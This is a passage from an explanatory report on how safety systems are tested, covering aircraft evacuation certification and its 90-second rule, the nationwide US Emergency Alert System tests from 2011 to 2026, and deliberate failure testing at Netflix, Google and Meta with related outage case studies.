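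European and American regulators accepted the result of the A380 evacuation trial and approved a maximum of 853 passengers (*A380 successful evacuation trial*, 2006). Airbus would have needed another demonstration to raise that limit, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

The journalist Kieran Daly was one of the volunteers and wrote about the demonstration in FlightGlobal. Half of the pool of more than 1,000 people were Airbus employees and half were members of local gyms. They first took an agility test, which Daly wrote would probably have excluded only the very elderly or infirm. The volunteers met the quotas for age and sex but were probably fitter than ordinary passengers. However, no airline planned to put anywhere near 853 people on an A380, and Daly gave a typical load as 450 to 550.

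In an Airbus test evacuation, one man broke a leg and 32 other people had minor injuries, the Associated Press reported. An Airbus spokesman said the number of injuries was in line with expectations for a trial of that size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation*.

### How to calculate an evacuation

Since 1978 manufacturers have had an alternative to the full demonstration. Under section 25.803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA can accept a combination of analysis and testing, but not analysis alone, if the combination provides equivalent data.

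The calculation treats each exit as a queue. The manufacturer first works out the preparation time, which runs from the start signal until the first person reaches the ground. It covers the flight attendant's reaction, opening the door, inflating the slide, the first person's hesitation and the trip down. Films of earlier demonstrations then show how many seconds pass between one evacuee and the next. If n people use the exit, the formula is:

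total time = preparation time + (n − 1) × seconds per person

The formula uses n − 1 because the preparation time already includes the first person. The evacuation ends when the slowest exit has finished.

Most of the data come from successful full-scale demonstrations of similar aircraft. Manufacturers can average the results of several tests and fill gaps with tests of single components. For example, they can time how fast a new slide inflates without any passengers, because passengers do not affect the result. They have to measure the flow of people again if they combine a door and a slide that nobody has tested together. The FAA requires a full demonstration when such tests and analysis can't establish the effect of a design change.

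The FAA's guide includes data from a demonstration of the Boeing 757-200. Suppose that an imaginary aircraft has three pairs of exits that perform like three of the 757's doors, and that 240 people, including the crew, must leave through one exit of each pair:

| Exit | Preparation time | Seconds per person | People | Total time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 8.1 s | 0.847 | 90 | 83.5 s | 6.5 s |
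| Middle | 11.8 s | 0.873 | 84 | 84.3 s | 5.7 s |
| Rear | 10.0 s | 1.154 | 66 | 85.0 s | 5.0 s |

At the front exit, for instance, the total is 8.1 + 89 × 0.847, or 83.5 seconds. The rear exit is the slowest at 85 seconds, so that is the calculated evacuation time, and the aircraft passes.

It passes only if the passengers split among the exits almost exactly as assigned. If five of the people assigned to the front exit went to the rear instead, the rear exit would need 90.8 seconds. If everyone took 10% longer to go through the doors, all three exits would exceed the limit.

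The FAA asks for a safety margin of at least 9 seconds, but the manufacturer can reach it by adding up the spare time at all the exits. The imaginary aircraft has 17.2 seconds on this measure, although its slowest exit has only 5. An aircraft with eight exits in use could meet the target with just over one second at each, so the rule requires less of each exit on bigger aircraft. Manufacturers can instead show that their estimate is cautious by assuming slower flow and longer preparation than average. This seems a better safeguard because it builds a margin into the estimate for every exit.

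Computer simulations could in principle explore many more situations than this formula. But as of 2012, nobody had presented one that the FAA would accept in place of a demonstration.

### Injuries, and how little one run reveals

The best argument for calculation is that demonstrations hurt people. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress on technical questions, published *Aircraft Evacuation Testing* in 1993. The report's chapter *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* gives injury figures for 19 demonstrations between 1972 and 1991. Of the 6,332 participants, 378 (6%) were hurt. Most injuries were minor, but some people broke bones.

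The worst injuries in evacuation tests came in October 1991, when McDonnell Douglas tried to raise the passenger limit of its MD-11, a wide-body airliner, from 390 to 410. It held two tests in a dark hangar in one weekend. The tests paralysed one woman and injured at least 46 other people, according to Stars and Stripes' *Jetliner evacuation tests injure 47, one paralysed* (1991).

The aircraft also failed to qualify for the extra seats. OTA noted that the conditions had been harsher than usual. The FAA had interpreted the darkness requirement so strictly that the company shielded even the light from its video monitors. The flight attendants also came from different countries and coordinated poorly. All of this was within the rules, so a different reading of them might have changed the result.

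McDonnell Douglas tried again in December 1992, this time combining testing with calculation. California's workplace safety agency would not let it repeat the test with slides in total darkness, so the company used ramps and lit the outside of the aircraft. It had already run ten tests with 100 people each to measure how fast people pass through the doors without slides. From these it calculated that 62 seconds with ramps was equivalent to 90 seconds with slides. The volunteers took 56 seconds, and the whole programme caused only four minor injuries. The FAA accepted the result.

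The FAA later made demonstrations safer. Since 2004 manufacturers have been able to start with the doors open and the slides inflated if they account for the time it would have taken to open and inflate them, so even a full demonstration can be partly calculated.

The other argument for analysis is that a demonstration is normally a single run. Knowing only that the aircraft passed once proves very little. The measured time gives more information, but its value depends on how much results vary between runs, which can't be estimated from one run. The A380's demonstration took 78 seconds. If results followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a repeat would have about a 4% chance of exceeding the limit. If the standard deviation were 15 seconds, the chance would be about 29%. Calculation can draw on many earlier tests, so it can at least include an estimate of the variation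 at each door.

In the early 1990s, an evacuation demonstration for a wide-body aircraft could cost more than $2 million, but that was insignificant next to the cost of developing the aircraft.

### What the calculation leaves out

Calculation works best for estimating how fast people will pass through doors and down slides, which OTA found manufacturers could usually predict under consistent test conditions. The behavior of a whole cabin is much harder to predict. Staff at Douglas, the McDonnell Douglas division that built the MD-11, considered their model more credible than a demonstration because human factors affect a demonstration so much. But human factors also affect real evacuations, so excluding them makes the result more consistent but no more relevant.

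In the 1970s the FAA built a computer simulation of evacuations that included some random variation. It predicted that 527 passengers would need 84 seconds to leave a Boeing 747. In the real demonstration they took less than 67 seconds, which the FAA attributed to the motivation of the passengers and crew. The simulation was more accurate for other aircraft, and overestimating the time is the safer error. But if it had underestimated the time by as much, an evacuation predicted to take 84 seconds would have taken more than 100.

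The formula can also fail to account for important changes to the cabin. In 1984 Boeing proposed to deactivate one of the five pairs of main-deck exits on some 747s and reduce the maximum number of passengers from 550 to 440. Each remaining pair would still serve 110 people, so the calculated time would be the same. But some exits would be more than 60 feet apart, and the formula contains no term for how far people walk. An FAA regional office approved the change based on analysis. After flight attendants' unions protested and Congress held a hearing, the head of the FAA announced his disapproval, and in 1989 the agency prohibited manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet.

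There is now a similar dispute over flight attendants. In Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth and Baldwin Urge FAA to Review How Reduced Crew Size Impacts* (2026), two senators object that American, Delta and United fly some twin-aisle aircraft with fewer flight attendants than floor-level exits. One attendant may have to operate two doors up to 19 feet apart. The FAA's approvals comply with its rule of one attendant per 50 seats. The senators also point out that Boeing certified its twin-aisle 787 by analysing earlier models, without a full demonstration. An attendant who has to reach a second door through a crowd could take longer to prepare it than attendants did in the tests that supplied the data. The FAA could settle this fairly cheaply with a partial test of the two doors.

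Outsiders also have trouble checking the calculations. The FAA can inspect the data behind an application, and its staff witnessed many of the original tests. But when OTA asked Boeing and McDonnell Douglas for the data behind their models, the companies gave it too little for a statistical analysis.

### From volunteers to real passengers

Both methods share a deeper problem, because the demonstration only loosely resembles a real accident and the calculation is meant to predict the demonstration's result. OTA concluded that the demonstration represents an aborted take-off at night with no fire, smoke or structural damage. No children or people with disabilities are on board, and everyone understands English. The volunteers also know they are not in danger, so they have no reason to panic.

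In the Federal Register (1995), the FAA described the test's purpose as showing evacuation capability under "a consistent set of prescribed conditions". It doesn't present the test as a forecast. The test can therefore serve as a benchmark for comparing aircraft even if no real evacuation takes 90 seconds. The 90-second limit applies to certification, so an airline doesn't break the rule when a real evacuation takes longer.

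Unlike severe nuclear accidents, evacuations are common enough to study. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998), citing preliminary data from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported about one a week in the United States in 1994 and 1995. The NTSB's *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000) covers 46 evacuations involving 2,651 passengers between 1997 and 1999. In 7 of the 19 evacuations in which crews deployed slides, at least one slide had a problem. About half of the surveyed passengers who had carry-on bags tried to take one with them. A demonstration allows for some faulty slides by keeping half of the exits shut, but it doesn't test whether passengers will try to take their luggage, because the bags in the aisles don't belong to the participants.

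Luggage may be one reason evacuations can take longer than the test, even in mild emergencies. Travelers United's *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 has 2 major problems in emergency evacuation* (2024) reports that some people were still on board an American Airlines aircraft two and a half minutes into an evacuation in San Francisco in July 2024, although there was little smoke and no damage to the aircraft. This is a passenger advocacy group's account of one event, so it is weak evidence of how often such delays occur.

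In late 2019 and early 2020, the FAA ran its own trials on a different concern, the shrinking space between seats. Its researchers timed volunteers leaving a mock-up cabin with different seat sizes and spacing, and found that the seats did not significantly slow the evacuation. But the volunteers were able-bodied adults under 60, and the FAA acknowledged that the results were not definitive for everyone else. After the agency published the study, its *Request for Comments in Minimum Seat Dimensions Necessary for Safety of Air* (2022) asked the public about seat dimensions.

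In September 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FAA updates its standards. The inspector general found that the agency had done too little research on passenger behaviour, including evacuations with carry-on bags. According to the audit's conclusions, as quoted by Senator Tammy Duckworth, the FAA mostly changed its standards after accidents, and the last accident to prompt an update was in 1991.

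The evacuation of Japan Airlines flight 516 shows how much a successful evacuation can differ from the test. On 2 January 2024 the Airbus A350 struck a coast guard aircraft while landing at Haneda Airport in Tokyo and caught fire. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, but all 379 on the airliner survived. The announcement system failed, so the crew used megaphones and their own voices. According to the airline, the last person left 18 minutes after landing.

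Only three of the eight exits were usable, two at the front and one at the back. A certification test would have provided four, one from each pair, but fire and smoke can make both doors of a pair unusable. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* warns that crews may be poorly prepared for this if their procedures assume that one exit of each pair will always work. Evacuating the imaginary aircraft in the table would take about 112 seconds if both rear exits were lost, even if the passengers split perfectly between the other two.

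Everyone on flight 516 survived mainly because the cabin stayed survivable for much longer than 90 seconds, and because most passengers left their bags and followed instructions. The certification test measures neither factor. OTA had cited a British accident analysis, which found that keeping heat and poisonous gas out of the cabin for longer would save more lives than any practical layout change to speed up evacuation.

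### The rules in 2026

As of the end of August 2026, Appendix J had not changed since 2004. In 2024 Congress ordered a study of the evacuation standards, covering matters such as carry-on bags, children, older passengers and people with disabilities. The FAA was supposed to finish it by 16 May 2025, but it was still incomplete a year later, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth. In June 2026 the agency proposed a broad update of its design standards for large aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* describes changes to exit markings, emergency lighting and cabin layouts, but none to the 90-second test.

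The FAA still lacks routine data on most real evacuations, a gap OTA noted in 1993. According to FAA (2022), a committee that reviewed evacuation certification between October 2019 and May 2020 recommended collecting accounts from passengers and cabin crew. In July 2026 the FAA invited comments on a plan to survey both groups, explaining that investigators normally gather this information only when an event counts as an accident. The FAA's *Passenger Evacuation Experience* lists a project budget of $82,329, less than a tenth of what a single full-scale demonstration could cost in the early 1990s.

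## Nationwide live tests of the US Emergency Alert System

The United States has tested its national warning system as a whole eight times since 2011, so there is a record of whether the faults found in one test remained in the next. A new type of aircraft normally undergoes at most one full evacuation test.

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) carries warnings through radio and television stations, cable systems and satellite services. Local officials and weather forecasters use it thousands of times a year, but it exists mainly to let the president speak live to the whole country in a catastrophe. As of 2013, no president had used it for that purpose.

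### Two routes for an alert

FEMA, the agency that evaluates local responders in nuclear exercises, sends out national alerts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, sets the rules for the stations. The FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013) describes the traditional route, which engineers call the daisy chain:

1. FEMA sends a digital code and live audio to a group of primary stations, mostly radio stations with their own power supplies. In 2011 there were 63 of them, all connected to FEMA by telephone.
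2. Selected local stations monitor the primary stations and rebroadcast the alert.
3. All the other stations and cable systems monitor those local stations and rebroadcast the alert to the public.

The whole process can take about 40 seconds. Each state's plan sets out which stations the others should monitor. The chain relies on radio because people could still listen on car or battery-powered radios if a national catastrophe cut off electricity and other communications.

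The second route uses the internet. FEMA puts a digital message on a server, and since June 2012 every station and cable operator in the system has needed equipment that can retrieve it. The message can include several languages. Stations that pick it up also broadcast it, so a station without a working internet connection may still receive it over the air. FEMA can use the same server to send Wireless Emergency Alerts to mobile phones.

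### The first test, in November 2011

FEMA sent the live presidential code at 2 p.m. Eastern time on 9 November 2011, after about two years of preparation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Emergency Alerting* (2013) that 61% of broadcasters and cable operators had filed their compulsory reports on the test by January 2013, more than a year after the deadline. Of those, 82% had received the alert, and 61% had passed it on to the stations that were supposed to monitor them.

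The most widespread fault was poor sound. Equipment at one primary station sent the message back to FEMA, and FEMA's system transmitted this copy on top of the original. Stations further down the chain received garbled audio and a second set of alert tones, which may have caused some equipment to end the alert early. Broadcasters in one state received only five or six words, followed by 20 seconds of silence.

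Three primary stations, in New Mexico, Alabama and American Samoa, also failed to broadcast the alert. Stations lower in the chain can't relay an alert they don't receive, even if their own equipment works, so about 90%, 70% and 100% of broadcasters in those places, respectively, missed it.

Oregon had the lowest reception rate of any state, at 6%. Portland had no primary station, so much of the state relied on a public radio station that received the alert by satellite. The audio was poor, a second set of tones arrived within seconds, and the station's equipment rejected the alert's location code. FEMA had used the code for Washington, D.C., because there was no code for the whole country. Only some manufacturers had designed their equipment to ignore the location in a presidential alert.

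Some failures came from the test itself. About two weeks beforehand, FEMA shortened the planned message from three minutes to 30 seconds because some cable viewers who could not hear the audio would have had no sign that it was only a test. One participant's equipment could not rebroadcast an alert shorter than 75 seconds. A real presidential address would probably last longer, so that failure is weak evidence of how the equipment would perform in an emergency.

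### Why the smaller tests missed the audio fault

Stations already ran weekly and monthly tests, FEMA regularly checked its connections to the primary stations, and the National Weather Service tested its own transmitters. Each test covered one part of the system, but the audio fault arose from an interaction between parts, when FEMA sent live sound to all the primary stations at once and one of them sent it back.

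Real local alerts didn't reveal the problem either, because they use recorded messages and don't open a live audio channel to the source. FEMA had tested the presidential code in January 2010 and January 2011, but only within Alaska. The FCC warned in February 2011 that the existing tests "may not expose vulnerabilities" because none of them ran from the top of the system to the bottom. Nine months later, the first full test exposed vulnerabilities that the earlier tests had missed.

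### What changed between tests

FEMA corrected the configuration that had let the message loop back, began connecting the primary stations by satellite, and added primary stations in Portland and Eugene. In April 2013, however, GAO criticised FEMA and the FCC for doing little about the remaining problems and for not setting a date for another test. It also found that 16 of the 33 state plans on the FCC's website dated from 2009 or earlier, including three from the 1990s. A station that followed an old plan might be monitoring the wrong source.

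In 2015 the FCC changed the rules for alert codes and adopted an electronic reporting system, according to CommLawBlog's *From 2011 nationwide test, lessons learned lead to system tweaks* (2015). FEMA ran the next nationwide test in September 2016, almost five years after the first, using a special test code instead of the presidential one. Over 21,000 stations and other providers took part, and the vast majority received the alert and passed it on, according to Media Confidential's *Nat'l EAS Test Reveals Areas For Improvement* (2016). The FCC concluded that the system was much stronger than in 2011, according to NPSTC's *FCC’s Public Safety Bureau Recommends Actions to Improve EAS*.

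The tests then became more frequent. Kurz's *Nationwide EAS Test Tally Reveals Decline in TV Performance* reports that in 2017 low-power FM stations did better and more participants had set up their equipment to monitor the internet route. The 2018 test was the first to include mobile phones, according to WYDaily's *Here’s why you might see a message from the president pop up* (2018). Tests followed in 2019 and 2021, with the FCC reporting better results in the second, according to the trade publication Radio World.

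*FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report (2024)* gives the FCC's figures for the last two tests with published results. The table compares them with GAO's figures for 2011. The percentages are shares of the participants that filed reports.

| Test | Route to stations | Mobile phones | Received | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Daisy chain | No | 82% | 61% |
| August 2021 | Over the air only | Only phones whose owners had opted in | 89.3% | 87.1% |
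| October 2023 | Internet and over the air | Yes, nationwide | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| November 2026 | Internet and over the air | No | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The rates have clearly improved among the participants that report. But the FCC thinks the improvement between 2021 and 2023 was probably due to the internet route, so the 2023 test was also easier. In a catastrophe that disabled the internet, the lower 2021 rates would be a better guide. FEMA has not run a nationwide test of the over-the-air route alone since 2021. Alternating between the two kinds of test would show whether that route is deteriorating while the internet route keeps the overall rates high.

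Participants reported less than a third as many complications in 2023 as in 2021, but more of them reported equipment failures and badly configured equipment. About 23% of the equipment either had outdated software or could no longer receive regular updates, according to the trade publication RBR. Equipment passed on the alert 93.6% of the time overall, and fully updated equipment did so 95% of the time. Even if all equipment performed that well, about 5% of participants would still fail to pass on an alert. Internet problems made up 6.1% of the complications in receiving the alert, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report Notes Internet Failures in Emergency Alert Test* (2024).

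The national average also hides very poor results in some regions. Radio Ink reported that in the worst-performing regions, mostly US territories, between 20.0% and 89.7% of participants passed on the alert in 2023. One was American Samoa, where every broadcaster had missed the alert in 2011. These territories have so few stations that even a complete failure there would barely change the national figure.

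### The November 2026 test

FEMA held the eighth nationwide test at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November 2026. Federal law requires a test at least once in every three-year period, according to EconoTimes' *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (2026). The previous test was three years and six weeks earlier, so whether this one was on time depends on how one counts the periods.

The message lasted 18 seconds and went out by the internet route in English and Spanish. Early reports suggested no major technical problems (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Apparent Hiccups*). These reports are weak evidence because they came within a few hours, which is enough time to notice a nationwide breakdown but not hundreds of silent stations scattered across the country.

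FEMA (2026) announced on the day of the test that it had "successfully conducted" it and would now review the results with the FCC. The stations' first reports were not due for another two days, so FEMA could know that it had sent the message, but not how many stations had broadcast it. FEMA (2023) was more careful, announcing on the day of that year's test only that the alert had been "made available to broadcasters".

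Stations had two months' notice of the 2026 test, which gave them time to update their software and check their settings. FEMA also sets a backup date in case conditions are bad. In 2011 Alaska dropped out because a severe storm meant officials might need the same channels for a real warning. That was sensible, but it means the tests avoid the kind of weather that damages transmitters and power lines.

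### What the stations' own reports leave out

All these rates come from self-reports. Each participant files three forms with the FCC, except stations that only repeat another station's programmes. For the 2026 test, the first form, with background information, was due by 30 October, and the second, with basic results, within 48 hours of the test. The third, with details of any problems, is due by 4 January 2027 (Burgett, Meltzer and colleagues at the law firm Wiley, *Nationwide EAS Test Coming November 17, 2026*, 2026).

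The short deadline for the second form is useful because engineers report what happened while they still remember it. But the results leave out broadcasters and cable operators that don't file, which can make a large difference. In 2011, 61% filed, and 82% of those had received the alert, or 50% of all broadcasters and cable operators. The true reception rate could have been anywhere from 50%, if every non-filer missed the alert, to 89%, if every non-filer received it, so the published 82% is near the top of the possible range.

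Stations that didn't file the compulsory form probably did worse than those that did, because a station that neglects the form may also neglect its alert equipment. A station that missed the alert also has a reason not to report it. But much of the equipment works automatically, so a small station could broadcast the alert correctly and forget to file.

Filing was still far from complete in 2017. According to Kurz, the participation rate that year was 78.5% for radio, 74% for cable and similar services, and 68.5% for television. The cable rate had risen from 52.9% in 2016. When so many new participants start to report, a change in the success rate may be partly due to the change in who is reporting.

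In 2023, the 23% of equipment that was out of date belonged to more than 4,500 participants, which implies about 20,000 participants in the data if each had one unit. GAO put the total at about 26,000 at the time of the first test. If that total has not changed much, about a quarter were missing from the 2023 data, and the true reception rate was roughly between 72% and 97%. This range overlaps with the one for 2011, so the filings alone can't prove that the whole system improved, although it very likely did.

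After the 2011 test, the FCC reminded participants that had not filed reports, received many more reports in November 2012, and planned to refer the remaining cases for possible enforcement. It keeps each participant's results confidential, so stations can admit failures more easily, but outsiders have a harder time checking their answers.

Summaries of the same test can also disagree. Texas broadcasters informally reported that fewer than 2% of their stations had failed to receive the 2011 alert from their assigned sources. GAO's analysis of the filings put the failure rate in Texas at 10%, though that figure also included cable operators, which did worse nationally.

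GAO did not run its own test, but its review was valuable because it supplied two figures missing from the FCC's report on the 2011 test. The FCC's report included a detailed table of reception rates and described the system as "basically sound", but it gave no overall rate for passing the alert on and acknowledged a "significant number" of non-filers without giving a percentage. GAO's figures, which came from the FCC's own data, make the result look considerably worse.

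Broadcasts are public, so the FCC could also check the filings directly by recording a random sample of stations during each test and comparing the recordings with what those stations reported. This would reveal false reports and show how stations that didn't file had performed.

### Stations that transmit and people who hear

Even a perfect record of transmissions would not show how many people received the warning. A small rural station and a big-city broadcaster have equal weight in the percentages, and a station can broadcast an alert that nobody understands. In 2011 some television captions moved too fast or were hard to read, and some stations broadcast the alert three minutes late.

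The FCC told GAO that it did not know what share of Americans had missed the 2011 test, because it had designed the test to assess the system's performance, not public reception. GAO pointed out that a national alert by radio and television would miss anyone not watching or listening. *Didn't Get Tuesday’s FEMA Emergency Alert Test? (Griffiths, 2026)* raises the same concern about people who now rely on streaming and online news. Mobile phone alerts could reach many of them, but the 2026 test did not include phones.

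FEMA's *IPAWS National Test*, a set of slides for the 2023 test, states that the national tests "reach all people in the U.S." After that test, FEMA ran a survey on the geographic reach of the phone alert. For radio and television, it planned to work out the reach from the stations' filings. Filings can show how many people live within range of a working transmitter, but not how many had a radio or television on.

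*Access Survey Report (2023)* asked 421 people directly about their experience of the 2023 test. It looked for barriers that prevent disabled people from receiving alerts, which a station's report would never show. The survey can't establish what share of people nationwide received the alert unless its respondents were representative. A random sample of the same size would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points, and would cost very little compared with interrupting every broadcaster in the country.

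## Deliberate failure testing at large technology firms

Some internet companies deliberately break parts of their own services every working day, while customers are using them, a practice engineers call chaos engineering. By comparison, the nationwide alert test interrupts American broadcasters about once every three years. The internet companies design, run and score their tests themselves, and they also supply most of the public evidence about how well the tests work.

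### An experiment on live users

Netflix engineers set out the method in *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017). They choose a measurement that shows whether the service is working normally. Netflix counts how many people start a video each second, which follows much the same curve every day. The engineers predict that the failure of a certain component won't affect this number. They then cause the failure for a small group of users and compare them with a control group.

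Netflix's bookmarks service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to start from the beginning. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix's software would test this. The software builds two small copies of the service that calls bookmarks. It then picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% as controls, and sends one group to each copy. In the experimental group, every call to bookmarks returns an error. If both groups start videos at the same rate, the prediction that people can still watch has held.

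Netflix experiments on its live service because no test copy fully matches it. Simulated users behave differently from real ones, and faults often come from interactions between parts. *Chaos Engineering*, a book by Netflix engineers published by O'Reilly, describes a hypothetical collapse in which every component behaves sensibly on its own. It argues that such systems are too complex for any single architect to predict.

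The tests also have to be frequent, because Netflix's engineers change the system hundreds of times a day. Suppose these changes break a recovery mechanism once a year on average, and each test finds any fault, which engineers repair immediately. The mechanism would then be broken about 37% of the time with yearly tests and about 1% of the time with weekly tests.

### Netflix, from one server to a whole region

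Netflix rents its servers from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Netflix's first failure-testing tool, Chaos Monkey, switches off randomly chosen servers during weekday working hours. Chaos Gorilla shuts down an availability zone, which is a group of data centres within a region. Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire region, and in 2017 Netflix ran it once a month.

Netflix can't switch off one of Amazon's cloud regions, so in a Chaos Kong exercise it redirects the region's users to other regions. That region keeps working, so the drill is less severe than a real outage. Moving the traffic once required senior executives to be on hand, but by 2018 it was routine, according to *Availability, Latency, and Cost* (Blohowiak, 2018). Netflix had also cut the time this took to about seven minutes, as *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* explains.

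Smaller experiments have exposed unexpected dependencies. *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) describes how Netflix engineers added a 30-millisecond delay between Subscriber, a service that helps authenticate users, and its cache, a fast temporary data store. When the delay affected half of that traffic, the rate at which people started videos changed measurably. Other experiments showed that some services were more critical to the business than their owners had intended.

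### Google's imaginary earthquake

Google's reliability engineers started its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The main event runs for several days each year and occupies hundreds of staff. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how organisers break live systems and forbid key experts and managers to help. Technical experts in a central command centre monitor all the tests and can reverse any that goes wrong.

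In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the headquarters. Some teams tried to move their services to their office workstations, but this failed because the headquarters was cut off. The loss of the data centre also disrupted the authentication systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over emergency duty, but the system for redirecting alerts to them depended on something the exercise had disabled.

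Human procedures failed as well. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people joined, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. When another test required a data centre to run on generators for a long period, staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put a six-figure fuel bill on a personal credit card.

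### Meta's disconnected data centres

Meta, then called Facebook, started its drills after Hurricane Sandy knocked out data centres on the American East Coast in 2012. *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* (Sverdlik, 2016) reports that the company timed every task and did not postpone drills for product launches. Bringing a data centre back took much longer than taking it down. SiliconANGLE (2016) notes that the drills described at the time cut off traffic but left the servers' electricity on.

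*Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes two main kinds of drill that the company had by 2018. Several times a week, at varying times of day, software redirected traffic away from one data centre. Every quarter, a more demanding "storm" test also cut the traffic between internal services, stopped the copying of data and isolated the data centre from the network.

The software checks conditions before and after each step. If a check fails or a step takes unusually long, the software halts and waits for a human operator. This happened only once in every several dozen tests. In a real disaster, operators can override the checks, and the company reviews each override afterwards.

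One drill revealed a hidden dependency during the restart. The software restored web traffic after 55 minutes, but a service that the web pages relied on was still off. Errors rose with the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service. The team then added the dependency to the restart instructions.

### What it costs to limit the damage

Live tests can hurt customers, and DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method, makes engineers responsible for containing the harm. Netflix's automated experiments run only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays and stop if too many users have trouble. Together, the experiments can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.

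These limits are sensible, but they make the tests less representative. The tests run only during working hours, when plenty of engineers are available, whereas fewer would be available for a fault at 3 a.m. A problem confined to one brand of television might also go unnoticed in the overall figures.

A small experiment can also miss an overload. Suppose a cache answers 90% of requests, so the database behind it handles only 10%. If the cache fails for 1% of users, the database gets about 9% more work and can probably handle it, but if the cache fails for everyone, the database gets ten times its normal load. Passing the small test every week wouldn't show whether the database would survive a full failure.

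Companies also leave out tests they expect to fail. Google exempts services with known weaknesses and counts them as having already failed. Netflix's automatic system skips experiments it classifies as unsafe. Causing an outage to confirm a known fault has little point, but a pass rate that left out these services would overstate the company's overall readiness.

Even a fair test can cover too narrow a failure. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system kept working. The experiment had not simulated what happened in a later incident, when that service's servers were missing from the directory that other services use to find them.

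### Do the tests reduce outages?

Netflix's best-known example comes from 20 September 2015, when a fault in DynamoDB, an AWS database, disrupted many large websites. Netflix wrote that it had only a brief problem because its Chaos Kong drills had prepared it to move traffic out of the affected region. *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) confirms that Netflix had some trouble but doesn't test the claim that the drills helped.

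Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that Meta used its traffic-moving software in more than 100 real incidents. In one, a configuration change crashed part of the search system in a data centre. The team detected the problem in 2 minutes and took another 7 to move the traffic away, so users were affected for about 9 minutes. Finding the cause took 20 minutes after detection, so waiting for a fix would have left users affected for at least 22. The drills had kept the software usable. Before Meta held them regularly, its tools had fallen out of date and often delayed its response to disasters.

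These accounts are good evidence that live tests find real faults and keep recovery tools working. They are weaker evidence that the tests reduce the total number or length of outages, because none compares the tested services with similar untested ones. Comparing teams that volunteered with those that did not could mislead, since careful teams may be more likely to volunteer. At Netflix, only a few teams regularly used the experiment software when it was voluntary. A company could get a better answer by introducing the tests to randomly chosen services first and counting outages in those services and in the rest.

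Real disasters have also exposed gaps in the drills. Krishnan, a DiRT leader, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions". *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) reports that, even with ample spare capacity, a common cause of critical outages was essential services depending on non-essential ones. Chaos experiments are meant to find this kind of fault.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

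Facebook's services went down for about six hours on 4 October 2021, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage had begun with routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. The company had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

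A second safeguard made things worse. Smaller facilities around the world answered requests for Facebook's internet addresses. Any facility that lost contact with the data centres stopped announcing itself to the rest of the internet, which would be useful if only one had a bad connection. But in this common-cause failure, all of them lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's servers.

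The engineers also lost their normal remote access, the emergency backup network and many of the tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

The storm drills helped with the last stage, when staff restored the services. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caches. Staff had practised increasing the load gradually, and they avoided another system-wide failure. That the drills helped is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible because they covered exactly this task.

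Facebook had never run a drill that simulated the loss of its whole backbone. Three years earlier, Veeraraghavan and colleagues had stated that the company's traffic-moving system assumed a disaster would affect only a fraction of the infrastructure. Hundreds of successful drills under that assumption could not show what would happen if it was wrong.

Another incident at Meta went better because staff had prepared for it. In *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), Meta engineers describe a fault in the scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs in a data centre. The scheduler relied on a storage service that it also controlled. A bug made the scheduler stop that service, which disabled the scheduler too, so engineers could not use it to undo the change. They moved users to other data centres and restarted the scheduler with separate tools they had tested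 in advance. The company checks for such circular dependencies but had missed this one. It has since made recovery drills mandatory for the team because engineers seldom used the recovery tools.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB, the database involved in the 2015 outage, failed again in AWS's northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automatic system that updates the database's internet address. Three independent copies of a program apply each new set of address records. One copy was running very late and replaced new records with old ones. Another copy then deleted the old records as out of date, which left the address empty, and the automatic system could not repair it.

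Engineers identified the problem within an hour, but they had to restore some of their internal tools before they could make further progress. They fixed the address at 2:25 a.m. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so the original fault accounted for less than a fifth of the total time.

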